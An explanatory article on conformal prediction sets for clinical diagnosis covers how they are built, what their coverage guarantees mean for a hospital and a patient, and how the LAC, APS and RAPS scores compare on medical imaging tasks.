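# Conformal prediction sets for clinical diagnosis and their use by clinicians

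## What is a conformal prediction set, and how is one built for a diagnosis?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty in a predictive model's output. It returns a prediction set, which is a list of plausible answers, instead of the single answer an ordinary model gives. In medicine, the answers are usually diagnoses. For example, a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions might return {nevus, melanoma}, meaning a harmless mole or a dangerous skin cancer, instead of only "nevus". The set can contain one diagnosis, several, all the candidates or none. The number of diagnoses in the set is called the set size, and a set of size one is called a singleton.

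The user first chooses the miscoverage rate, α, which is the acceptable share of sets that miss the true diagnosis. Setting α = 0.10 gives a coverage target of 90%, meaning that, averaged over patients, at least nine sets in ten will contain the true diagnosis. A short proof shows that this guarantee holds for any model, even one that guesses at random, without assuming that the data follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Its only assumption is about how the new patient relates to the earlier ones. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed the method from the second half of the 1990s, and medicine was among its first applications.

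### Why one label and a percentage can mislead

Neural networks that classify images usually produce their percentages with a function called softmax. The network first computes a raw number for each candidate diagnosis. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do. However, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that softmax does not match these outputs to how often the model is right. Too little training data, an imbalanced dataset or a poor choice of architecture can make the outputs much higher or lower than the model's actual accuracy.

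Probabilities are *calibrated* when they match how often the predicted events happen, which can be checked by counting. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a weather service that forecasts a 70% to 80% chance of rain on 50 days of the year. The forecasts are about right if it rains on 38 of those days, but too high if it rains on 20. A diagnostic model that reports "disease B, 75%" can be checked the same way, but a doctor cannot do this from a single patient.

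One remedy is to use held-out cases to adjust the model's percentages until they match the observed frequencies. Hullman and colleagues note, though, that the strongest versions of this approach, which aim to be right within many overlapping subgroups as well as overall, need more data than is practical once there are more than a few labels. Conformal prediction instead leaves the percentages as they are, whether or not they are accurate. It uses how low the percentage for the true diagnosis fell in past patients to set the cutoff for including a diagnosis in the list.

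### Building the set

Building a prediction set requires a trained model and a calibration set of patients with known diagnoses whose cases were not used in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest a moderate number of calibration cases, such as 500, and the skin-lesion study *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* also used about 500. Training cases can't be used for calibration because a model tends to fit them better than new ones, so a threshold based on them would make the prediction sets too small.

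For each calibration patient one computes a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a diagnosis fits the model's output badly. The simplest choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave the right answer 0.92, the score is 0.08; if it gave the right answer only 0.05, the score is 0.95. (Other scores exist and change how long the lists are, but the rest of the recipe stays the same.) Next one sorts the *n* scores from smallest to largest and picks out the one in position

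⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. That score is the threshold, q̂. When a new patient *x* arrives, every candidate diagnosis *y* gets a score in the same way, and it goes on the list if the score is no higher than the threshold:

C(x) = { y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q̂ }

Suppose, for example, that a dermatology clinic has 99 calibration patients and uses α = 0.10. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 0.15 in 90 of the 99 patients. For a new patient with a dark spot, the model gives probabilities of 0.55 for nevus, 0.30 for melanoma, 0.10 for keratosis (a rough, usually harmless growth) and 0.05 for anything else.

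| Candidate | Model's probability | Score | At or below 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| Melanoma | 0.30 | 0.70 | yes |
| Keratosis | 0.10 | 0.90 | no |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |

The prediction set is {nevus, melanoma}. A single-label program would have printed "nevus, 55%", and a hurried reader might have stopped there.

Lowering α raises the threshold or leaves it unchanged, so a list can gain diagnoses but never lose any. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the clinic's 99 scores instead of the 90th. With α = 0.01, it is the 99th, which is the largest. With α = 0.005, it would be the 100th, which does not exist, so the method lists all four diagnoses for every patient. For the same reason, a 90% target needs at least nine calibration patients.

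A prediction set can also be empty. If the model were so good that the 90th score was 0.40, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.60 to be included, and this patient, whose most likely diagnosis has a probability of 0.55, would get an empty set. In *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, Gammerman and Vovk (2008) treat an empty set as a warning that the case is unusual, and they advise looking at other values of α before giving up on the case.

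The score measures how poorly a particular diagnosis fits the model's output for the new patient. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) complains that some application papers instead describe it as a measure of how strange the patient is. Even a photograph of a carpet can get a low score for "nevus" if the network outputs a high probability for nevus.

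### Why the true diagnosis makes the list

The proof depends on ranking 100 patients, the new patient and the 99 calibration patients, from lowest to highest by the score of each one's true diagnosis. The new patient's score exists, although nobody knows it yet. If no two scores are equal and nothing sets the new patient apart from the others, the new patient is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places. The chance of a place among the first 90 is therefore 90 in 100.

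The true diagnosis is on the list exactly when its score is at or below the threshold, which is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If a new patient's score is below the threshold, at most 89 calibration patients are ahead in the line, so the new patient is in place 90 or earlier. If the score is above the threshold, at least 90 are ahead, so the new patient is in place 91 or later. The true diagnosis is therefore on the list exactly when the new patient is among the first 90 in the line, which has a probability of 90%.

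The wrong diagnoses don't affect this. The clinic has to score them too, because nobody knows which diagnosis is correct, but they can only make the list longer.

For any *n* and α, the same count gives a coverage of ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that this figure is exact when no scores are tied, and that ties can only raise coverage. The "+ 1" counts the new patient along with the *n* calibration patients, which matters in small samples. With ten calibration patients and a 90% target, the naive choice of the ninth smallest score would give a coverage of 9/11, or 82%. The formula picks the tenth, which gives 10/11, or 91%.

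The guarantee depends on nothing setting the new patient apart from the calibration patients. Formally, the patients must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. For example, if a clerk pulls patients at random from a hospital's archive without putting any back, the draws are exchangeable even though they are not independent, since each draw changes what is left.

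The assumption covers the calibration patients and the new one, but not the training data, which may come from a different distribution, as Hullman and colleagues point out. A hospital can therefore take a model that a vendor trained abroad and calibrate it on its own patients. It needs only the model's outputs, which helps when commercial software doesn't give access to the model's internals.

Exchangeability fails when the patients used to set the threshold differ from those who come later, for example because the clinic changes scanners or starts to see sicker people. A new patient's score is then no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores, and the proof no longer guarantees any level of coverage. Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over all patients and over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. Statisticians call this marginal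 coverage, and it does not guarantee 90% coverage for melanoma patients or for any individual patient.

### A poor model pays with longer lists

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. Suppose a second clinic buys a program that always gives one of the four diagnoses a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and suppose its top diagnosis is right for 80 of the 99 calibration patients. Those 80 patients have a score of 0.03 and the other 19 have a score of 0.99, so the 90th smallest score, which sets the threshold, is 0.99. All four diagnoses meet that threshold, so every list includes the correct diagnosis but is useless to the clinic. The lists are this long because the program gives its first choice a probability of 97% when it is right only 81% of the time, and does not distinguish among the other three diagnoses.

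If the scores are random, Angelopoulos and Bates explain, the prediction sets are random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage. With four candidate diagnoses and 90% coverage, each diagnosis would have a 90% chance of being included regardless of the patient, and the average set would contain 3.6 of the four.

Gammerman and Vovk compared a conformal method with a Bayesian one, which derives its intervals from an assumed account of how the data arise. They used artificial data and predicted a number instead of a diagnosis. When the assumptions were correct, the conformal intervals looked as good as the Bayesian ones, which were the best possible. They then had both methods assume that the relationships in the data were only 1% as strong as they really were. The conformal intervals grew wide but still contained the true value as often as they were supposed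 to. The Bayesian intervals hardly widened, and those with a nominal 90% coverage contained the true value only about 15% of the time. Gammerman and Vovk conclude that, at worst, conformal predictions become "useless (but at least harmless)". That is fair as a statistical claim, but a doctor who has to work through a list of every possible diagnosis might not agree that the list is harmless.

Coverage alone is a poor way to judge a conformal method, since a program that lists every diagnosis reaches 100%. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classifiers, reports that the set held the correct label in 79.7% of the cases where the single best prediction was wrong. That may matter a great deal for those patients, but much of any such figure follows from the model's accuracy and the sets' coverage. If a model is right for 70 patients in 100, and its sets always include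 the top label and cover 90 in 100, the sets must hold the true label for 20 of the 30 patients the model gets wrong, or 67%. The value of the sets depends on how many false labels they include with the true one.

### From abdominal pain to a cheap recipe

The idea is older than the neural networks it is now used with. The main example in Gammerman's 1996 inaugural lecture, republished with new remarks in *Machine Learning* (Gammerman, 2025), was a set of 6,387 patients with abdominal pain from a hospital in Scotland, each with 135 yes-or-no symptoms and one of nine diagnoses. Consultants got 76% of the diagnoses right, junior doctors 61% and the best program 74%. Later in the lecture, Gammerman discussed support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes. He objected that they label a point right beside the boundary as definitely as one far from it, and he wanted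 gradations instead.

Vapnik proposed predicting a new case's label without first learning a general rule. The method gives the case each possible label in turn and checks how well the completed data fit together. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik presented an early version in *Learning by Transduction* at a conference in 1998. Vovk also drew on the theory of what makes a finite sequence random, which he had studied in Moscow under the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the nonconformity score descends from a measure in that theory of how atypical one element of a sequence is. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing the first book on the subject with Vovk and Gammerman.

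The original form of the method, full conformal prediction, retrains the model for each possible diagnosis of each new patient. To test appendicitis, for example, one adds the new patient to the data with that diagnosis, retrains the model on all the data, and calculates the share of patients, including the new one, who look at least as unusual as the new patient. This share is the p-value of appendicitis, and if it exceeds α, appendicitis goes into the prediction set. With nine possible diagnoses, every new patient requires nine rounds of training, which is manageable for a small statistical model but impractical for a large network.

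Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman removed the obstacle in 2002 with split conformal prediction, the version used in the skin-lesion example. One part of the data is used to train the model once, and the other part, the calibration set, is used to calculate the threshold. Each new patient then requires only running the model and comparing a few numbers with the threshold. Because cases in the calibration set cannot also train the model, the lists may be somewhat longer than those from full conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the split version as the most widely used form of conformal prediction.

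### The likeness to a differential diagnosis

Doctors already work with a list called a differential diagnosis, the set of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, which they narrow down by examination and tests. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) drew this comparison in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* to argue that prediction sets suit clinical habits better than bare percentages do. They also interviewed four clinicians, which is thin evidence. One, a radiologist with 15 years of experience, told them, "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%." This radiologist wanted a verbal grade such as "highly confident" or "uncertain", which is not a list either.

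Like a good differential diagnosis, a prediction set can point to the test that would shorten it. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* describes a breast cancer patient whose set, at a threshold of 0.860, held three labels: hormone-receptor-positive with low HER2, hormone-receptor-positive with negative HER2, and indeterminate. HER2 is a protein that helps decide which drugs are suitable. The set shows what is uncertain, and the study concludes that the patient needs further tissue tests for HER2 before anyone chooses a treatment.

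A doctor's differential usually lists the likeliest or most dangerous condition first and gives reasons, whereas a prediction set has no order. Hullman and colleagues stress that the set also gives no measure of how credible each member is, and the difference between members can be large. Gammerman and Vovk report one patient with acute abdominal pain whose set at 95% coverage was {cholecystitis, dyspepsia}, an inflamed gallbladder or indigestion. Dyspepsia, the true diagnosis, had a p-value of 80.56%, while cholecystitis had 5.72%, just above the 5% threshold for inclusion.

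Comparing sets at different coverage levels recovers some of the lost order. The same patient's set shrinks to {dyspepsia} at 90% coverage and grows to five diagnoses at 99%, so a doctor who sees these two lists alongside the original can tell which diagnoses were only barely included. Another way is to print the model's probabilities next to the names, as Lu and colleagues do in an example with basal cell carcinoma at 0.51, squamous cell carcinoma at 0.27 and seborrheic keratosis at 0.13. But the guarantee covers only the list, not these probabilities, which are the same softmax values that were in doubt to begin with.

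The method also does not account for how dangerous a diagnosis is. In the skin-lesion example, the set included melanoma because the model gave it a probability of 0.30. At 0.14 it would have been excluded, although a dermatologist would still worry about melanoma at a much lower probability than that.

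## What does 90% coverage promise for one hospital and one patient?

The 90% in the standard theorem is an average over patients and calibration sets, but a hospital collects one calibration set, computes one threshold and may keep it for years. Its staff want to know how often the list will include the true diagnosis with that threshold. A patient wants to know how reliable the list is for someone with the same symptoms and scan. The theorem gives neither figure. The hospital's own coverage may be above or below 90%, and statisticians can describe in advance how far it may differ. For a single patient, no method can guarantee anything useful without further assumptions.

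### One hospital, one threshold

Suppose a hospital could see where each calibration score ranks in the whole patient population, as a percentile between 0 and 1. If the patients are independent draws and no scores tie, these percentiles behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the *k*th smallest of the *n* scores, with *k* = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Its percentile is the hospital's coverage, because a later patient's true diagnosis makes the list when its score is no higher than the threshold. The coverage therefore varies from one calibration set to another like the *k*th smallest of *n* evenly spread random numbers, which follows the distribution

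Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The mean of this distribution is k/(n + 1), the figure in the standard theorem. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the theorem controls only that mean, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration turns out badly. For a 90% target, the formula gives these values:

| Calibration patients | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Range of the middle 90% of calibrations | Chance of coverage below 85% |
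|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 90.9% | 74.1% to 99.5% | 20% |
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 90.0% | 84.7% to 94.4% | 6% |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 90.0% | 88.4% to 91.5% | under 0.01% |

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, trained a model on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue to recognise nine tissue types, two of them associated with colorectal cancer. They then calibrated it many times on small separate batches and measured each calibration's coverage on other images. The average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem requires. But 19% of the calibrations with ten images gave coverage below 85%, while almost none of those with 200 images did.

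The 19% matches the theory. With ten calibration cases, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, so coverage falls below 85% only if all ten lie in the lowest 85% of the population's scores. The chance of that is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 0.20.

Kladny and colleagues object that papers often advertise the guarantee as holding for calibration sets of any size, which suggests that ten cases are enough. Ten would be enough if the hospital recalibrated on fresh cases before each round of use, so that good and bad thresholds averaged out. In practice, it calibrates once or rarely. If a hundred hospitals each calibrated on ten cases, about twenty would have coverage below 85%, and the higher coverage at the other eighty would not help their patients.

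They recommend a guarantee that Vovk proved in 2012, which applies to the specific threshold a hospital uses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hospital's coverage is at least 1 − α − ε, where ε is the allowed slack and δ is the small risk of an unlucky calibration set. With ten calibration cases and a slack of five percentage points, the guarantee gives only an 80% probability of at least 85% coverage. Kladny and colleagues conclude that this guarantee becomes informative only with very large calibration sets. The size needed depends on the slack. With 99 cases, the probability of at least 85% coverage is 94%, but even with 999, there is about a 15% chance that coverage falls below 89%.

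A hospital can also be more certain of reaching 90% coverage if it uses a stricter threshold, as Angelopoulos and colleagues describe. With 99 calibration patients and the usual threshold, the 90th smallest score, the chance that coverage is below 90% is 46%. Using the 94th smallest score instead reduces that chance to 6%, but it raises average coverage to 94% and makes the lists longer. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the same Beta distribution for its small-sample correction. With ten patients, the usual threshold is already the largest score, and the chance of coverage below 90% is still 35%. To be 95% sure of reaching 90% coverage without listing every diagnosis, a hospital needs at least 29 calibration patients.

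The Beta distribution behind these figures requires independent draws from one population, whereas the 90% average requires only exchangeability. The distribution also applies only to split conformal prediction. For full conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score with which nearly 10% of large samples give a coverage of zero. The score is too contrived for anyone to choose in practice, but it still satisfies the 90% average.

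Staff can check the threshold's coverage on further patients with known diagnoses, but the result is noisy. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that measured coverage varies more than true coverage when the test sample is small. If a threshold's true coverage is 90%, staff who test it on 100 patients will often measure 87% or 93%.

### Why no method can promise 90% to each patient

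Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges have 95% coverage on average, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients.

A stronger guarantee, called conditional coverage, would be 90% coverage among patients with exactly the same data as the patient being diagnosed, whatever those data are. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible population when the data vary continuously, as scans and laboratory values more or less do.

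Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. They consider a patient with scan *x* and any diagnosis *y*, however implausible. They then construct a second population, identical to the real one except that, with a tiny probability ε, the next patient has exactly scan *x* and diagnosis *y*. The chance of seeing exactly scan *x* in the real population is zero, so everyone with that scan in the second population has diagnosis *y*. A method that achieves 90% coverage for every scan in every population must therefore list *y* for scan *x* at least 90% of the time in the second population.

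The hospital can't tell which of the two populations its patients come from, because samples of *n* patients from the two differ with a probability of at most *n*ε, and ε can be arbitrarily small. The method must therefore list *y* for scan *x* at least 90% of the time in the real population too. The same argument applies to every other diagnosis.

With four candidate diagnoses, then, the average list must hold at least 3.6 of them, which is no better than a model with random scores can do. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) derive this result from classical testing theory in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. They compare any such method to one that ignores the patient. It lists every diagnosis 90% of the time and none the other 10%. A method that makes the promise for all populations has to give uninformative lists even in a well-behaved one.

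The theorem does not rule out conditional coverage in every case. If the model uses only a few inputs with few possible values, such as sex and smoking status, the hospital can compute a separate threshold for each combination. Barber and colleagues also mention methods that assume disease probabilities change smoothly from one patient to a similar one. Those methods approach conditional coverage as the sample grows, but the guarantee depends on the smoothness assumption.

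### How people misread the guarantee

In a 2023 *Nature Medicine* commentary, *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues argue that accuracy across a population does not help a patient who asks the doctor, "Are you sure?" They propose conformal prediction, which they say gives "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". In their example, a patient with a headache gets a personal shortlist of possible causes, guaranteed to contain the true one at a level such as 95%.

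Jessica Hullman singles out this commentary in her list of misconceptions. She agrees with its aim but objects that only relaxed versions of conditional coverage are achievable, with "no truly personalized quantification of uncertainty". She is right about the mathematics, because the 95% describes the procedure across many patients. The list of possible diagnoses does depend on the patient's own data, and a doctor can learn from a long list that the model cannot narrow down the diagnosis. Several of the same researchers repeated the call for rigorous personal assessments in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (2025).

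A clinician also cannot read the 90% as the chance that the particular list on the screen contains the true diagnosis. That chance is zero for an empty list and 100% for a list of every candidate. A list of one diagnosis may not have a 90% chance either, because the theorem does not guarantee coverage separately for each list size.

Hullman also warns that newer variants need added assumptions to keep their coverage when the patient population changes. Even the least demanding one she knows of requires the user to choose which kinds of change to protect against. Some sceptics wrongly dismiss the whole approach because its simplest version guarantees coverage only on average, although other versions offer coverage by diagnosis or by patient group.

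### What approximate methods can offer

One compromise is to promise coverage for every group of patients above a certain size, without naming the groups. Running the ordinary method at 99.5% coverage is enough to promise 95% coverage in any group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. Even if all the misses fell on one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members. The resulting sets are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

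Coverage is much easier to guarantee for groups named in advance. A hospital can sort its calibration patients into bins, say by age, and compute a threshold for each bin. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage then holds within every bin. But each threshold is based on fewer patients, so by the Beta formula the coverage in a small bin can be far from the target.

Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, look for the patients whose diagnosis the standard method is most likely to miss. They found that when a model's first choice was wrong, coverage fell as the model's confidence rose. A hospital doesn't know at the time whether the first choice is wrong, so their method uses a trust score as a substitute. The score is the distance from the new case to the nearest training case of any other class, divided by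 the distance to the nearest training case of the predicted class. A low score means that the new case looks more like some other class. The method aims for the target coverage at each combination of confidence and trust score. It generally made coverage more even on four large collections of everyday photographs, and it improved coverage across skin types on clinical skin images without using skin-type labels. The coverage still applies to groups of patients with similar confidence and trust scores, not to an individual patient.

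### When experts disagree about the true label

All these guarantees concern the label in the calibration data, which may not be the patient's actual disease. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) notes that confirming a condition often takes invasive and expensive tests, so datasets record the majority vote of several doctors instead. If six dermatologists diagnose nevus and four diagnose melanoma, the dataset records nevus, and the prediction set {nevus} counts as a success even though it omits the diagnosis four of the ten gave.

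Stutz and colleagues calibrated on such votes in their study of skin conditions, with a coverage target of 72%. Coverage fell about 10 percentage points short on average when measured against the full range of expert opinion. Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, turns the opinions on each calibration case into weights, here 0.6 for nevus and 0.4 for melanoma. It then draws labels at random with those weights and calibrates on the drawn labels. When doctors give ranked lists instead of single answers, higher-ranked conditions get more weight.

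Drawing one label per patient preserves the usual 1 − α guarantee, but the result depends heavily on which labels are drawn. Drawing several makes the result more stable, but each patient then appears several times in the calibration data, which breaks exchangeability. Stutz and colleagues can then prove coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target, though coverage in their experiments stayed close to the target. Another variant sets aside part of the calibration data to bring the proven level back to almost 1 − α. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies e-values, a different measure of statistical evidence, to the same problem. None of these methods can correct a mistake that all the experts share, because the guarantee refers to their combined opinion.

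In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) compared prediction sets with the labels of several experts. They used Pap smears from 294 women at a hospital in rural Kenya, cut into small tiles. Four experts labelled all 438 test tiles as normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion or artefact. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had already dropped tiles on which no two experts agreed, so disagreement in practice may be greater.

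They tried three models with three scoring methods each. At a 95% coverage target, the sets contained the majority label on 89% to 98% of tiles. But across all settings, the sets exactly matched the experts' labels on only about a third of tiles. One combination had 97% coverage but an exact match on 18% of tiles. Another matched the number of labels the experts used on 93% of tiles, but matched the labels themselves on only 29%. A long set was therefore a fair sign that a tile was ambiguous, but a poor guide to which diagnoses the experts were torn between.

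Exact agreement is a harsh test for these sets, because their thresholds came from majority votes and the method was not designed to reproduce every opinion. Four other experts might also have chosen different labels. A separate concern is that, with the simplest score and a 90% target, the sets covered the majority label only 81% to 86% of the time. If the 1,441 calibration tiles had been independent, chance could hardly explain this gap, because coverage would have stayed within about two points of the target. But the tiles were not independent, since up to 24 came from one slide. High-grade lesions were also more common in the test tiles (9%) than in the calibration tiles (4%).

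## How long are the lists, and which scoring method keeps them short?

A hospital can use any nonconformity score and keep the coverage guarantee, but the choice of score affects how long the lists are and which patients get long ones. Three scores are standard for image classifiers, and all are calculated from the model's probabilities. On medical images, they have usually given lists of similar average length, and improving the probabilities has shortened the lists more than changing the score.

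### Three scores for one patient

The score in the skin-lesion example, 1 minus the probability of the diagnosis, is called LAC ("least ambiguous set-valued classifier") or THR ("threshold"). It depends only on the diagnosis's own probability, so the same probability cutoff applies to every patient. In that example, the cutoff was 0.15.

The adaptive prediction sets (APS) method, which Yaniv Romano, Matteo Sesia and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2020, instead scores each diagnosis by adding its probability to those of all more probable diagnoses. For the patient with the dark spot, melanoma scores 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85.

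Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for low rank:

RAPS score = running total + λ × max(0, rank − k)

Here *k* is the number of places free of penalty, and λ is the penalty for each place below them. With *k* = 1 and λ = 0.10, the same patient gets these scores:

| Diagnosis | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Melanoma | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
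| Keratosis | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The scores have different scales, so each needs its own threshold, calculated from the calibration patients. If the thresholds were 0.85 for LAC, 0.96 for APS and 1.05 for RAPS, the LAC and RAPS lists would contain nevus and melanoma, and the APS list would also contain keratosis.

LAC aims for the shortest lists on average. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that if the model's probabilities are the true ones, no other method with the same overall coverage has a smaller average set size. Each diagnosis makes a list one item longer and adds its own probability to the coverage, so the way to reach 90% coverage with the fewest diagnoses is to take the most probable ones first, across all patients, and stop at 90%. For difficult patients,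 whose probability is spread thinly over many diagnoses, each diagnosis adds little coverage, so LAC tends to give them short lists that often omit the correct diagnosis.

APS is designed to make coverage more even across patients. If the probabilities are accurate, a list whose probabilities add up to 90% has a 90% chance of containing the correct diagnosis for that patient, so difficult patients get long lists and easy ones get short lists. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) describes APS as an approximation to conditional coverage. But real networks often give small, unreliable probabilities to many labels, and APS may add dozens of these labels to the list before the total reaches the threshold. The penalty in RAPS keeps them off the list.

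The RAPS penalty helps most when there are many labels. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (Boman, 2026) compared the scores on everyday photographs, averaging set size over a range of miscoverage rates up to the model's own error rate. With 1,000 possible labels, APS sets averaged 15.5 labels and RAPS sets 9.9. With 100, the averages were 6.7 and 4.9. With ten, APS sets were slightly smaller, at 1.19 labels against 1.35. Many medical tasks have about ten labels or fewer, so the penalty has few unlikely labels to remove.

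The running total also gives a poor score when the model is confident and right. If a patient has a nevus and the model gives it 0.99, the APS score is 0.99, which is worse than the score of keratosis in the table. When there are many such patients, the threshold rises and everyone else's lists get longer. The usual remedy is to count only a random fraction of the diagnosis's own probability. In *A Conformalized Learning of a Prediction Set* (Hirsch and Goldberger, 2024), this shortened the average APS list from 4.1 labels to 2.3 on a collection of CT images with 11 organs. But the same scan can then produce different lists on different runs. A small fixed fraction avoids this, and Boman found that it worked consistently better than a random one.

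### Why some lists are empty

With LAC, empty lists become common when the model's accuracy is higher than the coverage target. If the top label is right for 99% of patients and the target is 90%, LAC can reach the target only by dropping the correct top label from some lists, which leaves those lists empty.

*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and coverage for a model that classifies nine cell types. The model's top label was correct for about 99% of the test images, but its prediction sets included the correct label for only 89.7% at a 90% target and 79.7% at an 80% target. At the 90% target, at least 9% of the images had a correct top label that their set left out. LAC, APS and RAPS all give the top label the best score, so a set that leaves it out under any of these methods is empty.

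Sadinle and colleagues offer two ways to fix empty lists. The simpler one puts the top label on every empty list. The other lowers the cutoffs gradually, adding as little as possible to the average set size, until no list is empty. They recommend the second when the aim is to find ambiguous cases, because the first gives a single label to patients who may need two. Neither fix can reduce coverage. Empty lists can reflect unusual patients, but Sadinle and colleagues point out that they can also mean the model can support a higher coverage target, in which case the hospital can ask for 95% or 99%.

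### Set sizes on medical images

*LATA* (Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these medical comparisons, covering nine tasks on tissue slides, eye images and chest X-rays. The models match an image to written descriptions of the possible findings, and each threshold came from a calibration set averaging 16 images per label. At a 90% coverage target, LAC averaged 3.99 labels, APS 4.05 and RAPS 4.16. LAC also had slightly lower coverage than APS (89.0% against 90.0%), so the two are practically tied. The RAPS penalty was only 0.001 per place, too small to change much.

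In the nine medical tasks, APS sets were 0.06 labels larger than LAC sets, a smaller difference than the general literature would suggest. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes APS sets as much larger than LAC sets, and *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) presents large sets as the tradeoff for APS's better coverage of subgroups.

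In *Towards Reliable Few-Shot Adaptation of Pathology Foundation Models via Conformal Prediction*, Narendra, Panda and Maurya (2026) adapted general pathology models to two datasets using only a few labelled examples and found that LAC performed best overall. They judged the methods partly by four new measures they designed to reflect clinical reliability and workload, so "best" does not mean only the shortest lists. Still, LAC is a reasonable first choice when there are few possible labels and few labelled cases.

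Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, show a risk of tuning a score only for short lists. Their model identified which of 11 organs appeared in small CT images from the public OrganAMNIST collection, with 93.2% accuracy. When they chose the RAPS penalty that gave the shortest lists, only 10 of 17,778 test images got more than one label. Overall coverage was 93.2%, above the 90% target, but only six of the ten lists with more than one label contained the right organ.

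Ten images give only a rough estimate of coverage on hard cases. A larger problem is that about 1,200 of the other 17,768 images received a single wrong label with no indication of uncertainty. The method was in effect an ordinary classifier, and it met the coverage target because the classifier's accuracy was already above that target.

Their remedy is to group images by set size and choose the penalty that brings coverage in the worst-covered group closest to 90%. In every configuration of their sensitivity tests, this rule gave a penalty of zero, which turns RAPS back into APS. The average list grew to 1.09 labels and coverage rose to 95.7%. The lists gained at least 1,600 labels in total, and about 450 more lists included the right answer, or roughly one for every 3.6 labels added. That may well be worthwhile, but it doesn't support their statement that the 90% then "applies to every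 patient".

| Task and study | Score | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine imaging tasks, Bozorgtabar and colleagues | LAC | 89.0% | 3.99 |
| | APS | 90.0% | 4.05 |
| | RAPS | 90.1% | 4.16 |
| OrganAMNIST, Octadion and colleagues | LAC | 80.5% | 0.82 |
| | RAPS, tuned for short lists | 93.2% | 1.00 |
| | RAPS, tuned for even coverage | 95.7% | 1.09 |
| OrganAMNIST, Hirsch and Goldberger | APS, random fraction | 92.2% | 2.29 |
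| | RAPS, random fraction | 90.0% | 2.26 |

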